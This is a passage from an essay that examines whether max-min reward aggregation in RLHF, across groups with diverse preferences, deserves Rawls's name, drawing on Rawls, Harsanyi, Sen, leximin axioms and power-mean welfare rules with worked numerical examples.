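Rawls noticed this agreement in 1974, but he did not know whether it could be extended to three or more classes. Shenoy and Martin prove that it can if the available distributions satisfy a condition that Rawls calls chain connection. They define this to mean that if one available distribution gives both the top and bottom classes at least as much as another does, it also gives every middle class at least as much.

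The two rules can come apart when chain connection fails. Suppose that a society with three classes can choose between these distributions:

| Distribution | Top class | Middle class | Bottom class | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P | 14 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Q | 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

All three rules reject equal shares, because every class does better under both P and Q. Maximin and leximin choose Q, where the bottom class gets 6. The two-stage rule chooses P, because both P and Q are efficient (moving from either to the other would hurt someone) and P has the smaller gap. Chain connection fails because Q gives more than P to the top and bottom classes but less to the middle. If Q gave the middle class 12, nobody would be worse off under Q than under P, so P would no longer be efficient and all three rules would choose Q.

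Shenoy and Martin consider cases like this unusual, because Rawls expects chain connection to hold in a society that already secures equal liberties and fair opportunity. RLHF gives no similar reason to expect it. The figures in the table could represent the rewards of three groups: a top group that likes brevity, a bottom group that likes technical language and a middle group that wants full explanations in plain words. Moving from P to Q might then mean making replies shorter and more technical. Max-min training would favour that move because the bottom group would gain one point, even though the middle group would lose four.

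Shenoy and Martin show that maximising the minimum can lead to a different choice from maximising the average even where chain connection holds, although Rawls and Arrow both suggested that the two would then have the same practical consequences. For example, the condition holds for a distribution of 10, 7 and 5 and one of 20, 6 and 4, because neither is higher at both the top and the bottom. Maximising the minimum leads to the first, while maximising the average leads to the second.

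### Who attaches Rawls's name to max-min

Few papers on training language models from preferences explicitly appeal to Rawls, and the best-known methods are described in other terms. Chakraborty and colleagues credit Sen's "Egalitarian rule", Mukherjee and colleagues write of group fairness, and Ramesh and colleagues present their method as robust optimisation, the mathematics of guarding against the worst case. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies RLHF with several parties, also uses "Egalitarian" for the goal of raising the worst-off party's welfare. It proves that learning improves with more data at the same rate whether developers use this goal or average welfare. The choice between the two is therefore mainly a decision about fairness, which may be why writers link it to a philosopher.

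*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a closely related paper that predates MaxMin-RLHF, describes a model trained to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. The model drafts 16 statements, a reward model predicts how far each person would agree with each one, and the system picks the draft with the highest combined score. A setting called α determines how much low scores count, and Bakker and colleagues call the range of possible rules a "Utilitarian-Rawlsian axis".

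*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning outside language models, sets out the mathematics of such a family of rules. For two scores, s₁ and s₂, the usual formula is:

combined score = ((s₁^(1 − α) + s₂^(1 − α)) / 2)^(1 / (1 − α))

With α at 0, this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, it approaches the square root of the two scores' product, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lower score. Suppose one policy earns scores of 8 and 2 and another earns 5 and 4. The first policy wins by 5 to 4.5 when α is 0, but the second wins by about 4.5 to 4 when α is 1, and by 4 to 2 in the limit of large α. "Rawlsian" here refers to that limit, the end of the scale most averse to inequality. Rawls did not present his principle as an extreme setting on such a scale. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the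 paper by Bakker and colleagues as an example of combining several rewards, but they do not adopt its Rawlsian label.

The clearest recent case is Blair and Larson (2025), *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, which uses language models that are already trained to write text. Each person is represented by a language model that reflects their opinion. A person's utility for a statement depends on the probability their model assigns to it, and the system searches for the statement that maximizes the lowest utility across people. Blair and Larson describe this measure as "drawing from Rawls' maximin principle". The search found statements that served the least satisfied person better than those from earlier methods. The formula is very close to the max-min objective, but it takes the minimum over individuals and is used to choose one statement without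 changing any model.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) also use Rawls's name for a formula applied to utility, which they call "Rawlsian maximin", when testing how models divide goods. In one example, the available divisions include ones that give two people utilities of 45 and 65, 80 and 40, or 35 each. The first counts as Rawlsian because the worse-off person gets more than in any other division, although the second has the highest total and the third is perfectly equal. They add in a footnote that this approach can be thought of as welfarist and that some people call it egalitarian.

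Researchers in neighbouring fields make stronger claims. *Pessimistic Evaluation* states that the difference principle is "formally defined using maximin". *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) adjusts a hiring classifier to raise its accuracy for the worst-served demographic groups, and says this puts the difference principle into operation. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), on automated decisions about people, defines "Rawlsian fairness" as maximising the lowest group's utility. The link also predates RLHF for language models. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an AI agent that would maximise the lowest utility any human assigned to an outcome, and connects the idea with Rawls. It notes that such utilities are subjective, and that such an agent would help only the least contented.

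Other papers cite Rawls without equating his principle with max-min. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists him among several sources for the idea of a welfare function, then adopts a weighted sum that can give more weight to lower scores. *Justice After Identity* (2026) is about language models but takes only the original position from Rawls. It suggests that a model might come closer than a human respondent to Rawls's imagined chooser because it has no fixed material standpoint.

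*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* uses the terms most carefully. It treats the difference principle as max-min applied to a particular context under specific conditions, and uses the plain term "maxmin" for algorithms, where the context differs. A defender of the Rawlsian label can accept this account, but must then show that training a language model meets those conditions, not just that it uses the same formula.

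## The view that Rawls's principle is not a maximin rule

Some papers that name a max-min formula after Rawls assume that people in the original position would choose by the maximin rule. On this reading, applying the maximin rule to a whole society gives the difference principle, and applying it to a language model gives the max-min objective.

Rawls accepted only part of this view. He thought the maximin rule was a poor guide to most decisions, and he later argued for the difference principle without it. But he had used the rule in a passage that many readers took for his main argument, so he is partly responsible for the confusion.

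### Why Rawls avoided the name

At the end of §13 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls remarks that economists may wish to call the difference principle the maximin criterion. He says he has "carefully avoided this name" and gives three reasons.

One reason not to call the difference principle a maximin rule is that economists generally understand maximin as a rule for choice under great uncertainty, whereas the difference principle is a principle of justice. Suppose a legislature knows for certain that one tax law would leave unskilled workers with $20,000 a year and another would leave them with $22,000. The difference principle still applies to this choice, but the maximin rule does not, because the outcomes are certain.

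His next reason is that the principle has a much narrower use than the name "maximin" suggests. Rawls means it mainly for judging the basic structure of society by people's shares of primary goods, whereas "maximin" can also describe a ranking of exam marks or search results.

The last reason is that calling the principle maximin might suggest that the main argument for it assumes people are extremely averse to risk. Rawls admits that the principle has some relation to such an assumption, but he denies that his theory makes it. He says that many considerations unrelated to risk aversion favour the principle.

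Rawls added these remarks to the 1971 text in early 1975, when he revised the book for a German translation. Less than a year earlier, he had used "maximin criterion" in the title of his paper for economists. The revised text did not come out in English until 1999, so the economists who wrote the principle as a maximin formula in the 1970s had no warning in the book against doing so.

### The table and the three conditions

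Rawls separates the principle from the rule in §13 but connects them in §26, where he suggests that it is useful "as a heuristic device" to think of his two principles as the maximin solution to the problem of social justice. They are the principles a person would choose for a society where an enemy would assign their place. The parties in the original position do not believe that they have such an enemy, because Rawls does not want them to reason from false premises. The comparison is meant to show how cautious their choice is.

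He explains the rule with the table of gains and losses in the first section. He also mentions a rule that seems more natural at first, which is to take the decision with the highest expected gain. A decision's expected gain is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Rawls gives no probabilities, so the table below shows the expected gains for two made-up sets of probabilities. All figures are in hundreds of dollars.

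| Decision | Possible outcomes | Worst outcome | Expected gain if chances are equal | Expected gain if chances are 10%, 10% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −7, 8, 12 | −7 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Row 2 | −8, 7, 14 | −8 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Row 3 | 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

Both rules favour row 3 when the circumstances are equally likely, but they differ when the third is much more likely than the others. If row 2 offers an 80 per cent chance of winning $1,400 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $800, a person who maximises expected gain chooses it, while a person who follows maximin still chooses row 3.

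Rawls calls maximin an "unusual rule" and says that it is clearly not a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty in general. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he names three features of a situation that make the rule plausible:

1. The person has good reason to disregard probabilities, for instance because nobody can estimate them reliably. Someone who knew that the third circumstance had an 80 per cent chance would be wasting that knowledge by following maximin.
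2. The person cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures. If $500 covers everything the person needs, the chance of $1,400 is not worth much.
3. The other decisions have outcomes that the person could hardly accept. A loss of $700 or $800 might mean losing a home.

None of these features is a matter of temperament. Someone with ordinary attitudes to risk could sensibly choose row 3 if all three held.

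Rawls then argues that the original position has all three to a high degree. The veil of ignorance leaves the parties with no basis for estimating what their society is like or where they will stand in it. His two principles secure a satisfactory minimum, including equal basic liberties, which the parties do not want to risk for more money. Other conceptions of justice may lead to institutions the parties would find intolerable. His example is the utility principle, which some people have thought would justify serious infringements of liberty, if not slavery or serfdom, when the benefits to others are large enough.

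Here too, Rawls made stronger claims in the first edition (1971). He wrote that he had defined the original position as a situation in which the maximin rule applies, and that the original position had the three features to the fullest possible degree. In 1975 he removed the first statement and softened the second. Critics in the early 1970s were responding to the stronger version.

The same section discusses an objection to the difference principle that also applies to the maximin rule. Suppose one option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, it may be worth choosing the second option for its guaranteed 0.5. When n is 1,000, maximin still selects the second option, giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee 0.001. Rawls agrees that this choice becomes irrational when n is large enough. The difference principle seems to have the same fault, since it could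 make the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better off depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny.

Rawls replies that real societies do not face such a case, rather than defending the choice the formula would dictate in it. Nobody can move money between social classes in every possible combination, and a society that secures equal liberties and fair opportunity has a limited range of distributions open to it. Higher rewards for some presumably pay for training or meet the needs of organisations, and so help others too. This answer relies on facts about economies, so a developer who applied the formula to group rewards would need some other reason to think that a huge loss for one group could never depend on a tiny gain for another.

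### Harsanyi's attack on the rule

The best-known criticism of the maximin rule came from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he welcomed the original position and pointed out that he had used much the same idea in the 1950s, before Rawls did. But he thought Rawls had spoiled it by choosing the wrong decision rule.

In Harsanyi's main example, a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. The worst outcome is being stuck in the dull job if he stays and death if he goes, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

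He would instead have people maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose the New Yorker values the dull job at 40, the good job at 100 and death at minus one million. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the Chicago job has an expected utility of about 99, and the New York job has 40. The flight would have to be about 60 times as dangerous before the New York job became the better choice.

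Rawls had no need to dispute this example. It meets his third condition, because death is an outcome the New Yorker could hardly accept, but it fails the first two, because airlines' safety records give good estimates of the risk and the New Yorker cares a great deal about having a better job. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) insists that he never proposed maximin as a general principle for decisions under risk and uncertainty. He writes that doing so would be "simply irrational", as Harsanyi argues, and that the two had never disagreed about this.

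Harsanyi's other argument is harder to set aside, because it covers the original position itself. He grants that maximin is sometimes sensible, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to a choice that is as good or nearly so. When the two rules give very different results, he thinks that maximin is always the one at fault. He then argues that people in the original position would choose the principle of average utility, under which the best institutions are those that produce the highest average:

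1. Rational people's preferences satisfy certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. Mathematicians have proved that anyone who satisfies the full set of these conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, using some set of probabilities.
3. People in the original position therefore cannot avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. If they follow maximin, they act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person.
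4. They have no reason to think this more likely than being anyone else, so in a society of n people they should give each place a probability of 1/n.
5. Their expected utility is then the average utility of the society. With three people at 10, 6 and 2, it is a third of 18, or 6.

To support the third step, Harsanyi imagines offering someone a choice of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who takes the first bet implicitly judges that the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. He adds that the fourth step can also be read as a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight from the outset.

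Rawls replies that probabilities must rest on established facts or well-supported beliefs. The parties know that economic and social conditions are good enough for a democracy, but they don't know whether their society has the political will to sustain one. Germany between 1870 and 1945, he says, had the resources and the educated population but not the will. So the parties cannot work out how likely they are to live under tolerant or oppressive institutions. The example of the bets does not refute him. A person who knows nothing about the election can still pick a bet, and Harsanyi can assign a probability to the choice afterwards, but that probability describes the choice and gives no reason for making it.

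In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls gives the condition about probabilities "a relatively minor role" and relies on the other two conditions: that his principles guarantee an acceptable minimum, and that the utility principle allows outcomes far below it. He also says that following maximin in the original position is compatible with maximising expected utility, if "utility" means only how well an option serves citizens' fundamental interests. This is close to Harsanyi's view of when maximin is sensible.

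Harsanyi and Rawls still disagree about whether other gains can justify restricting basic liberties. Harsanyi thinks that a poor country might be justified in curtailing some civil liberties if this set off enough economic growth. Rawls describes the parties in the original position as trustees, who may not risk the freedoms of the people they represent. He argues that if they accepted a risk to minority religions in the hope of belonging to the majority, they would show that they did not understand what religious belief means to believers. Someone might still hold that enough of one interest can always make up for the loss of another. Rawls calls the resulting disagreement an apparent impasse and largely leaves it there, though he allows that the discussion might go further.

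Utilitarians have tried to narrow the gap by changing what counts as utility. Rawls notes that Harsanyi later excluded malice, envy and other antisocial preferences, so a majority's pleasure in persecuting a minority would no longer count in favour of persecution. Rawls asks what justifies this exclusion in a theory that measures good by the satisfaction of preferences, and suspects that it tacitly relies on a theory of basic rights.

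Even if Rawls is right about liberty, his argument does not yet support the difference principle. People do gamble with income, as the New Yorker does in moving to Chicago, and few would say that an extra thousand dollars a year can never be traded for something else. The difference principle applies only once the liberties are secure, so it needs a separate argument.

### Reasons that do not use the rule

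*A Theory of Justice* contains the beginnings of an argument for the difference principle that does not rely on the maximin rule. In §12, Rawls says that inherited talent is as morally arbitrary as inherited wealth, so a society has no more reason to let incomes depend on such talent than on such wealth. He offers this as preparation for the principle, because in his theory a strict argument has to show what people in the original position would agree to.

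In §26, a few pages before he mentions maximin, Rawls sketches an argument for the difference principle that does not use a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The parties begin with equal division because none can reasonably expect more than an equal share and none has reason to accept less. But if some inequalities would make everyone better off, parties who are not envious have no reason to forbid them. Because the parties start from equality, Rawls says, those who gain least have a kind of veto, and those who gain more must be able to justify the arrangement to them.

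In the 1974 paper, Rawls promised to give reasons "completely independent" of the choice rule. One practical reason is that citizens can usually tell who the least advantaged are and whether a policy helps them, while a principle of utility requires them to estimate and add up everybody's gains. A principle that people can check is better suited to be the public standard for a society's institutions. Harsanyi similarly allowed that maximin can be a useful approximation in the study of income tax, because it depends less on detailed comparisons of different people's utilities.

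The 1974 paper also gives a reason based on what people can sincerely promise, which Rawls calls the strains of commitment and explains more fully in *Justice as Fairness*. Someone who makes a risky choice can intend to get out of the consequences if things go badly, but someone who makes an agreement has to live with the result. Because the parties are agreeing on principles permanently, they must ask whether they could honour a principle from any position it might put them in. Under the utility principle, people with the least might have to accept even less so that others could have more. The difference principle requires the better off to forgo some possible gains, but they still have more than the people who benefit from this.

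The 1974 paper also presents the criterion as a natural point of agreement between strict equality and average utility. Strict equality would forbid inequalities that help everyone, and average utility would allow some people to lose to raise the total. This gives the parties a reason to consider the criterion, but it hardly shows that no other compromise would be better. One rival is to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which Rawls later treated as the most serious competitor to his principle.

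### Two comparisons instead of one

In a preface written in 1990 for the revised edition, Rawls says he would now divide the argument from the original position into two comparisons, each between his two principles and a different rival. *Justice as Fairness* follows this plan and adds a guaranteed minimum to the second rival.

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls's proposal | Equal liberties, fair opportunity and the difference principle | The same |
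| The rival | Average utility as the only principle | Equal liberties and fair opportunity, then average utility with a guaranteed minimum ("restricted utility") |
| What the choice decides | Whether the basic liberties are secure | How to share income and wealth once the liberties are secure |
| Rawls's main reasons | The maximin rule's second and third conditions, and the strains of commitment | Publicity, reciprocity and stability |

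The maximin rule works well in the first comparison, because average utility on its own might sacrifice a minority's freedom. It is much less useful in the second, where both options protect freedom and guarantee a minimum. If that minimum is decent, neither option exposes anyone to an outcome as bad as religious persecution, so the third of Rawls's conditions largely fails. Rawls says his earlier presentation led Arrow, Harsanyi and others, "not unreasonably", to think that the difference principle depended on a great aversion to uncertainty. He thinks relying on such an aversion would be a "very weak argument".

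The case he puts in its place can be shown with figures for two classes of equal size:

| Arrangement | Worse-off class | Better-off class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| B | 5 | 14 | 9.5 |

If the guaranteed minimum is 5, restricted utility favours B, and the difference principle favours A. Moving from A to B would take one point from the worse-off class so that people who already have more could gain five. Rawls thinks this violates reciprocity, under which those who are ahead should not gain at the expense of those who are behind. Publicity, the condition that citizens know which principle their institutions follow, strengthens the argument. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's claim that when the more advantaged publicly affirm the difference principle, they show the less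 advantaged "in the clearest possible way" that they accept reciprocity. The less advantaged then have more reason to support their institutions. Rawls also objects that restricted utility is vague, since people will disagree about how high the minimum should be.

Otsuka thinks the appeal to reciprocity supports the wrong principle. In the example, both A and B benefit everyone compared with equal shares. Rawls reaches A by ordering the possible arrangements and stopping where the worse-off class begins to lose, but Otsuka argues that nothing justifies this ordering. The worse-off class could refuse B and hold out for A, but the better-off class could just as well refuse A and hold out for B. If reciprocity requires only that everyone gain from giving up equality, it allows B, the arrangement with the higher average. Otsuka concludes that the natural way to repair Rawls's argument leads to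 restricted utility. A defender of Rawls would have to show why the worse-off class's complaint about B counts for more than the better-off class's complaint about A. The claim in §12 that nobody deserves their talents might help, but it is a different argument from reciprocity.

Researchers who use the difference principle to train language models are using the part of Rawls's theory that he thought hardest to defend. In the 1990 preface he writes that he still believes in the principle, but that the case for it is "less evident" and is unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity. He adds that his theory would achieve its primary aim if the parties merely preferred his principles to average utility, or even if they chose the mixture of liberties, opportunity and utility.

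### What people would choose behind the veil

Philosophers still disagree about whether the parties would choose the difference principle. Johan Gustafsson argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018) that they would reject it even if Rawls were right that they cannot estimate their chances of being any particular person. He says that in some cases the parties can see that the principle is in nobody's individual interest.

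Suppose, for example, that one arrangement gives two people 4 each, while under another a fair coin decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 3. The parties don't know which person they are, but this doesn't matter because both people have an even chance of 10 or 3 under the second arrangement. If 3 is enough to live on, each party has good reason to prefer the second arrangement. But one person will end up with 3, so a principle that maximises the lowest final share selects the first.

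Rawls's principle compares expectations, and both people can expect 6.5 before the coin falls, so on that reading it too would favour the second arrangement. A critic could answer that the loser still has to live on 3, whatever the expectation was beforehand.

Alexander Motchoulski and Phil Smolenski (2019) defend Rawls against Gustafsson in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*. They object that Gustafsson treats what is rational for one person as rational for a group choosing together, an assumption they think takes utilitarianism for granted. They also argue that his cases ignore the limits that fairness places on the parties, since Rawls designed the original position to put impartiality ahead of individual advantage. If they are right, neither maximin nor expected utility nor any other decision rule could settle by itself what the parties would agree to.

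In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey (1987) asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. The students then drew an income class at random and were paid according to it. Most groups chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, and maximising the lowest income attracted very little support.

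This result is awkward for Rawls, because the students' favourite principle closely resembles restricted utility. But the students were choosing between final incomes, paid in small sums of cash. Their choice did not affect anyone's liberties, opportunities or social position, so it did not test a principle about primary goods over a whole life. They also knew that a random draw would decide their place, which is closer to Harsanyi's version of the original position than to Rawls's.

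More recently, Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues ran five studies with about 2,500 participants for *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). In a game about harvesting trees, some players had better land than others, and participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the group gather as much as possible or give priority to the worst-off player. Participants who did not know their own position were more likely to choose priority for the worst off than participants who did. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, and those who did not know their position more often gave fairness as their reason.

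The finding fits Rawls's claim that concern for the worst off need not come from fear of ending up among them. It is weaker support for the difference principle itself, because the participants were comparing results in a game, so this experiment did not test primary goods either. It also did not offer the option of a high total with a guaranteed minimum, which was so popular with the students.

The students' choices count against the common assumption that ordinary people who don't know their place will want to maximise the minimum. But no experiment of this kind can show what Rawls's parties would choose. Rawls describes them in §25 as "theoretically defined individuals", and treats how well human beings can reason like them as a separate question.

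### What Rawls rejected and what he kept

Rawls rejected maximin as a general decision rule, and he denied that the difference principle depends on an extreme fear of risk. He kept the rule as an aid to thinking about the first comparison, where the basic liberties are at stake. He also kept the equity criterion, but only as a principle for the basic structure.

Rawls's criticisms of the maximin rule do not count against max-min training as such, because a developer who compares the rewards of several groups is ranking outcomes for different people, as the equity criterion does, rather than preparing for the worst of several possible futures. But a developer who argues that any cautious person behind the veil of ignorance would choose the max-min objective cannot rely on Rawls's later defence of the difference principle, which appeals to what citizens living under the same institutions can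 justify to one another.

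## The view that max-min needs no support from Rawls

A developer could accept everything Rawls said about maximin and the difference principle and still train a model to maximize its lowest group reward. On this third view, max-min over groups is a welfarist rule that uses group reward to measure how well off each group is. Its defenders must show that the rule ranks policies acceptably, but they don't have to show that a group reward is a primary good or that a language model belongs to the basic structure.

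Chakraborty and colleagues defend their method in roughly this way. They adopt the Egalitarian rule as a means to a single model that respects different preferences without bias against minorities. *MPO* (2025), which presents a way to combine policies trained for different preferences that uses less compute, also describes MaxMin-RLHF as an egalitarian strategy and cites Sen for it. Some writers keep Rawls's name only as a label for the formula, as when *Optimal Voting* (2026) calls the minimum "*Egalitarian* or Rawlsian" welfare. This is harmless as long as no argument depends on the name.

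### Sen and the axioms for leximin

Before Sen, most work in social choice theory followed Kenneth Arrow in using only each person's ranking of the options. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen developed a framework that starts from numbers for how well off each person would be and leaves open how far those numbers can be compared between people. The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that if nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which the same person's preferences always prevail.

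Sen defined leximin in connection with Rawls's work, so crediting Sen does not remove Rawls from the rule's history. But economists have since derived leximin from conditions that mention neither primary goods nor an original position. Building on Hammond's 1976 result, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that it is the only rule that meets these four:

- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.
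- **Strong Pareto:** an option is better if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- **Independence:** the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two.
- **Hammond's equity condition:** suppose two options affect only two people, who disagree about them, and one person is worse off than the other under both. The better option is the one that the worse-off person prefers.

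Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and Ben 100, while another gives Ann 2 and Ben 3. Ann is worse off than Ben either way, so the second option is better by Hammond's condition, even though Ann gains one point and Ben loses 97. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves call this kind of concern for equity "extremist".

Lack of information is one reason to accept such a condition. In a second proof, d'Aspremont and Gevers replace Hammond's condition with three others. The first is that the planner can compare people's levels of welfare but not the size of their gains and losses. The second is separability, which means that people whose welfare is the same under every option don't affect the ranking. The third excludes the rule that gives priority to the best off.

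The example shows how these conditions lead back to Hammond's condition. If the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 100 convey only an order, the planner could equally write them as 1, 98, 99 and 100, in which case Ann would gain 97 points and Ben would lose one. A planner who knows only the order cannot tell the two cases apart, and so must side with Ann in both or with Ben in both. Separability extends this to cases with other, unaffected people, and the third condition rules out always siding with Ben.

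This is a weak reason to ignore Ben's loss if the planner could have measured it. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the planner can compare gains but not levels, the first three conditions in the list single out the sum of utilities instead. They also doubt that a planner who can compare people at all would save much by comparing only levels. The argument is weaker still for reward models, because their scores have no fixed zero from which to compare levels.

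Strictly, these proofs support leximin, and plain max-min fails two of the conditions. *Pessimistic Evaluation* illustrates how max-min fails strong Pareto by comparing utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Max-min treats the two as equal, although one person does better in the first and nobody does worse.

Max-min also fails separability. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 1 and 8, another gives them 1.1 and 2, and a third group gets 0.5 from both. The minimum is then 0.5 for both policies, so max-min ranks them equally. If the third group got 5 from both, max-min would favour the second policy. A group with nothing at stake therefore determines whether the rule helps the first group, much like the earlier group whose reward hardly responds to training.

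Averaging can also be derived from axioms. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on RLHF with users who disagree, justifies adding up users' utilities by a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem applies if every person and society as a whole rank gambles by expected utility, and if society treats people alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society must then rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

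Max-min conflicts with the assumption that society ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose a long reply gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0, while a short reply gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for either reply, but a model that tosses a coin between them gives each group an expected 0.5, so max-min ranks the coin toss above both replies. A ranking by expected utility can't place a gamble above all its possible outcomes, because the gamble's value is an average of theirs. A defender of max-min can answer that society should not rank gambles by expected utility, because the coin toss is fairer in giving both groups a chance. *The Sign Estimator* also acknowledges that its utilities are for certain outcomes, whereas the theorem is about gambles.

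### From the average to the minimum

Developers don't have to choose between the average and the minimum, because both belong to a family of rules called power means:

score = ((r₁^p + r₂^p + … + rₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The group rewards r₁ to rₙ must be positive. This is the formula given earlier for the "Utilitarian-Rawlsian axis", with p in place of 1 − α. It gives the average at p = 1 and the geometric mean at p = 0, and it approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Economists call the geometric mean, the nth root of the rewards' product, Nash welfare.

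*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* compares three members of this family: the average, Nash welfare and the minimum, which is plain max-min without leximin's tie-breaking. The paper's opening example has two equally large parties and three options, which could be a long, a medium and a short reply. The long reply gives the parties 1 and 0, the medium one gives them 0.5 each, and the short one gives them 0 and 1. All three replies average 0.5, and pooled choices cannot distinguish them either. Nash welfare and the minimum both favour the medium reply, by 0.5 to 0. As long as all rewards are positive, Nash welfare also rises whenever any group gains, so it satisfies strong Pareto.

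A different family appears in the work of Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*:

score = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × r))

This too runs from the average, at α = 0, to the minimum, as α goes to negative infinity. Park and colleagues chose it because it satisfies six axioms, including separability and the requirement that adding the same constant to every group's reward must not change the choice. Power means violate that requirement, although multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves their choices unchanged. The violation matters because developers have to add a constant to learned rewards to make them positive. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

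Park and colleagues also combine rewards at a different stage. They compute a score for each reply from the groups' rewards for it, then average over replies. In the coin-toss example, the long and short replies each have a minimum reward of 0, so a policy that alternates between them also scores 0. Under the max-min objective the same policy scores 0.5, because each group's reward is averaged over replies before the minimum is taken. Alternating can therefore raise the score under one method but not the other, even when both use the minimum.

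Training for the average is easier than training for the other rules in the family, so *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) turns the problem into a series of weighted averages. The paper mostly combines scores for qualities such as harmlessness and humour, but treats groups with separate rewards as a special case. The developer sets a target, such as that every score should be at least 1.5. In each round the algorithm measures how far each score is below the target, raises the weights on those furthest below, and finds a policy for the new weighted average. If the developer already has a policy for each quality, the algorithm can combine those policies with almost no further training.

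Xiong and Singh compared this method with MaxMin-RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For harmlessness and helpfulness, their method's lowest score was 0.03, against −0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF. But for harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, with 1.15 against 1.10.

### Keeping the majority from deciding everything

The practical case for max-min is that under it, a group's influence does not depend on how much data the group supplied, as long as its reward model is accurate. In the tests described earlier, max-min training helped the smaller group that pooled training had neglected.

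However, an average that weights every group equally also stops a group from prevailing just because it supplied more data. A simulation in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that learning separate rewards matters a great deal. The simulation had 24 parties with three broad kinds of preference, and half supplied twice as much data as the others. Weighting the parties equally in a single pooled reward model still left a large gap in Nash welfare. Policies chosen for Nash welfare from separately estimated rewards did better, and also beat ordinary pooling on the average and the minimum.

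The minimum adds protection against a majority that is counted as several groups. Suppose developers start with one majority group and one minority group, then split the majority into nine groups with identical preferences. In an equally weighted average, the majority's share of the weight rises from a half to nine tenths. The minimum does not change, because each of the nine groups has the same reward as the original majority. This is an advantage for a developer who is unsure how finely to divide the annotators.

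A drawback of max-min is that the majority may have almost no influence when it disagrees with the worst-off group. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe leximin as a dictatorship of a rank instead of a named person. Whoever is worst off prevails over everyone above them, unless the worst-off position is equally good under both options.

### Ten groups and a tenth of a point

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies that serve ten groups:

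| | One group's reward | Reward of each of the other nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.1 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Policy B | 1.0 | 8 | 7.3 |

Max-min ranks A above B because A's lowest reward is 1.1 and B's is 1.0. Compared with B, A gives the first group 0.1 points more and the other nine groups 54 points less in total. The ranking would be the same if B gave each of the nine a million points. The main objection to max-min as a rule about welfare is that it ignores such losses. This objection assumes that the rewards measure something worth having on a common scale.

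Anyone who accepts Hammond's condition has to accept that A is better than B. We can get from B to A in nine steps, each of which raises the first group's reward by a ninth of 0.1 and lowers one other group's from 8 to 2. Each step affects only two groups, and the first is the worse off of the two both before and after, so by Hammond's condition the step is an improvement. If every step is an improvement, A is better than B. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to reject the condition, even though it seemed modest when applied to two people.

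**Leximin** does not help. It differs from max-min only when the lowest rewards are equal, and here they are not.

**Softer power means** can help, depending on p:

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 1.91 | 7.30 | B |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 1.88 | 6.50 | B |
| p = −1 | 1.85 | 4.71 | B |
| p = −5 | 1.62 | 1.58 | A |
| Minimum | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |

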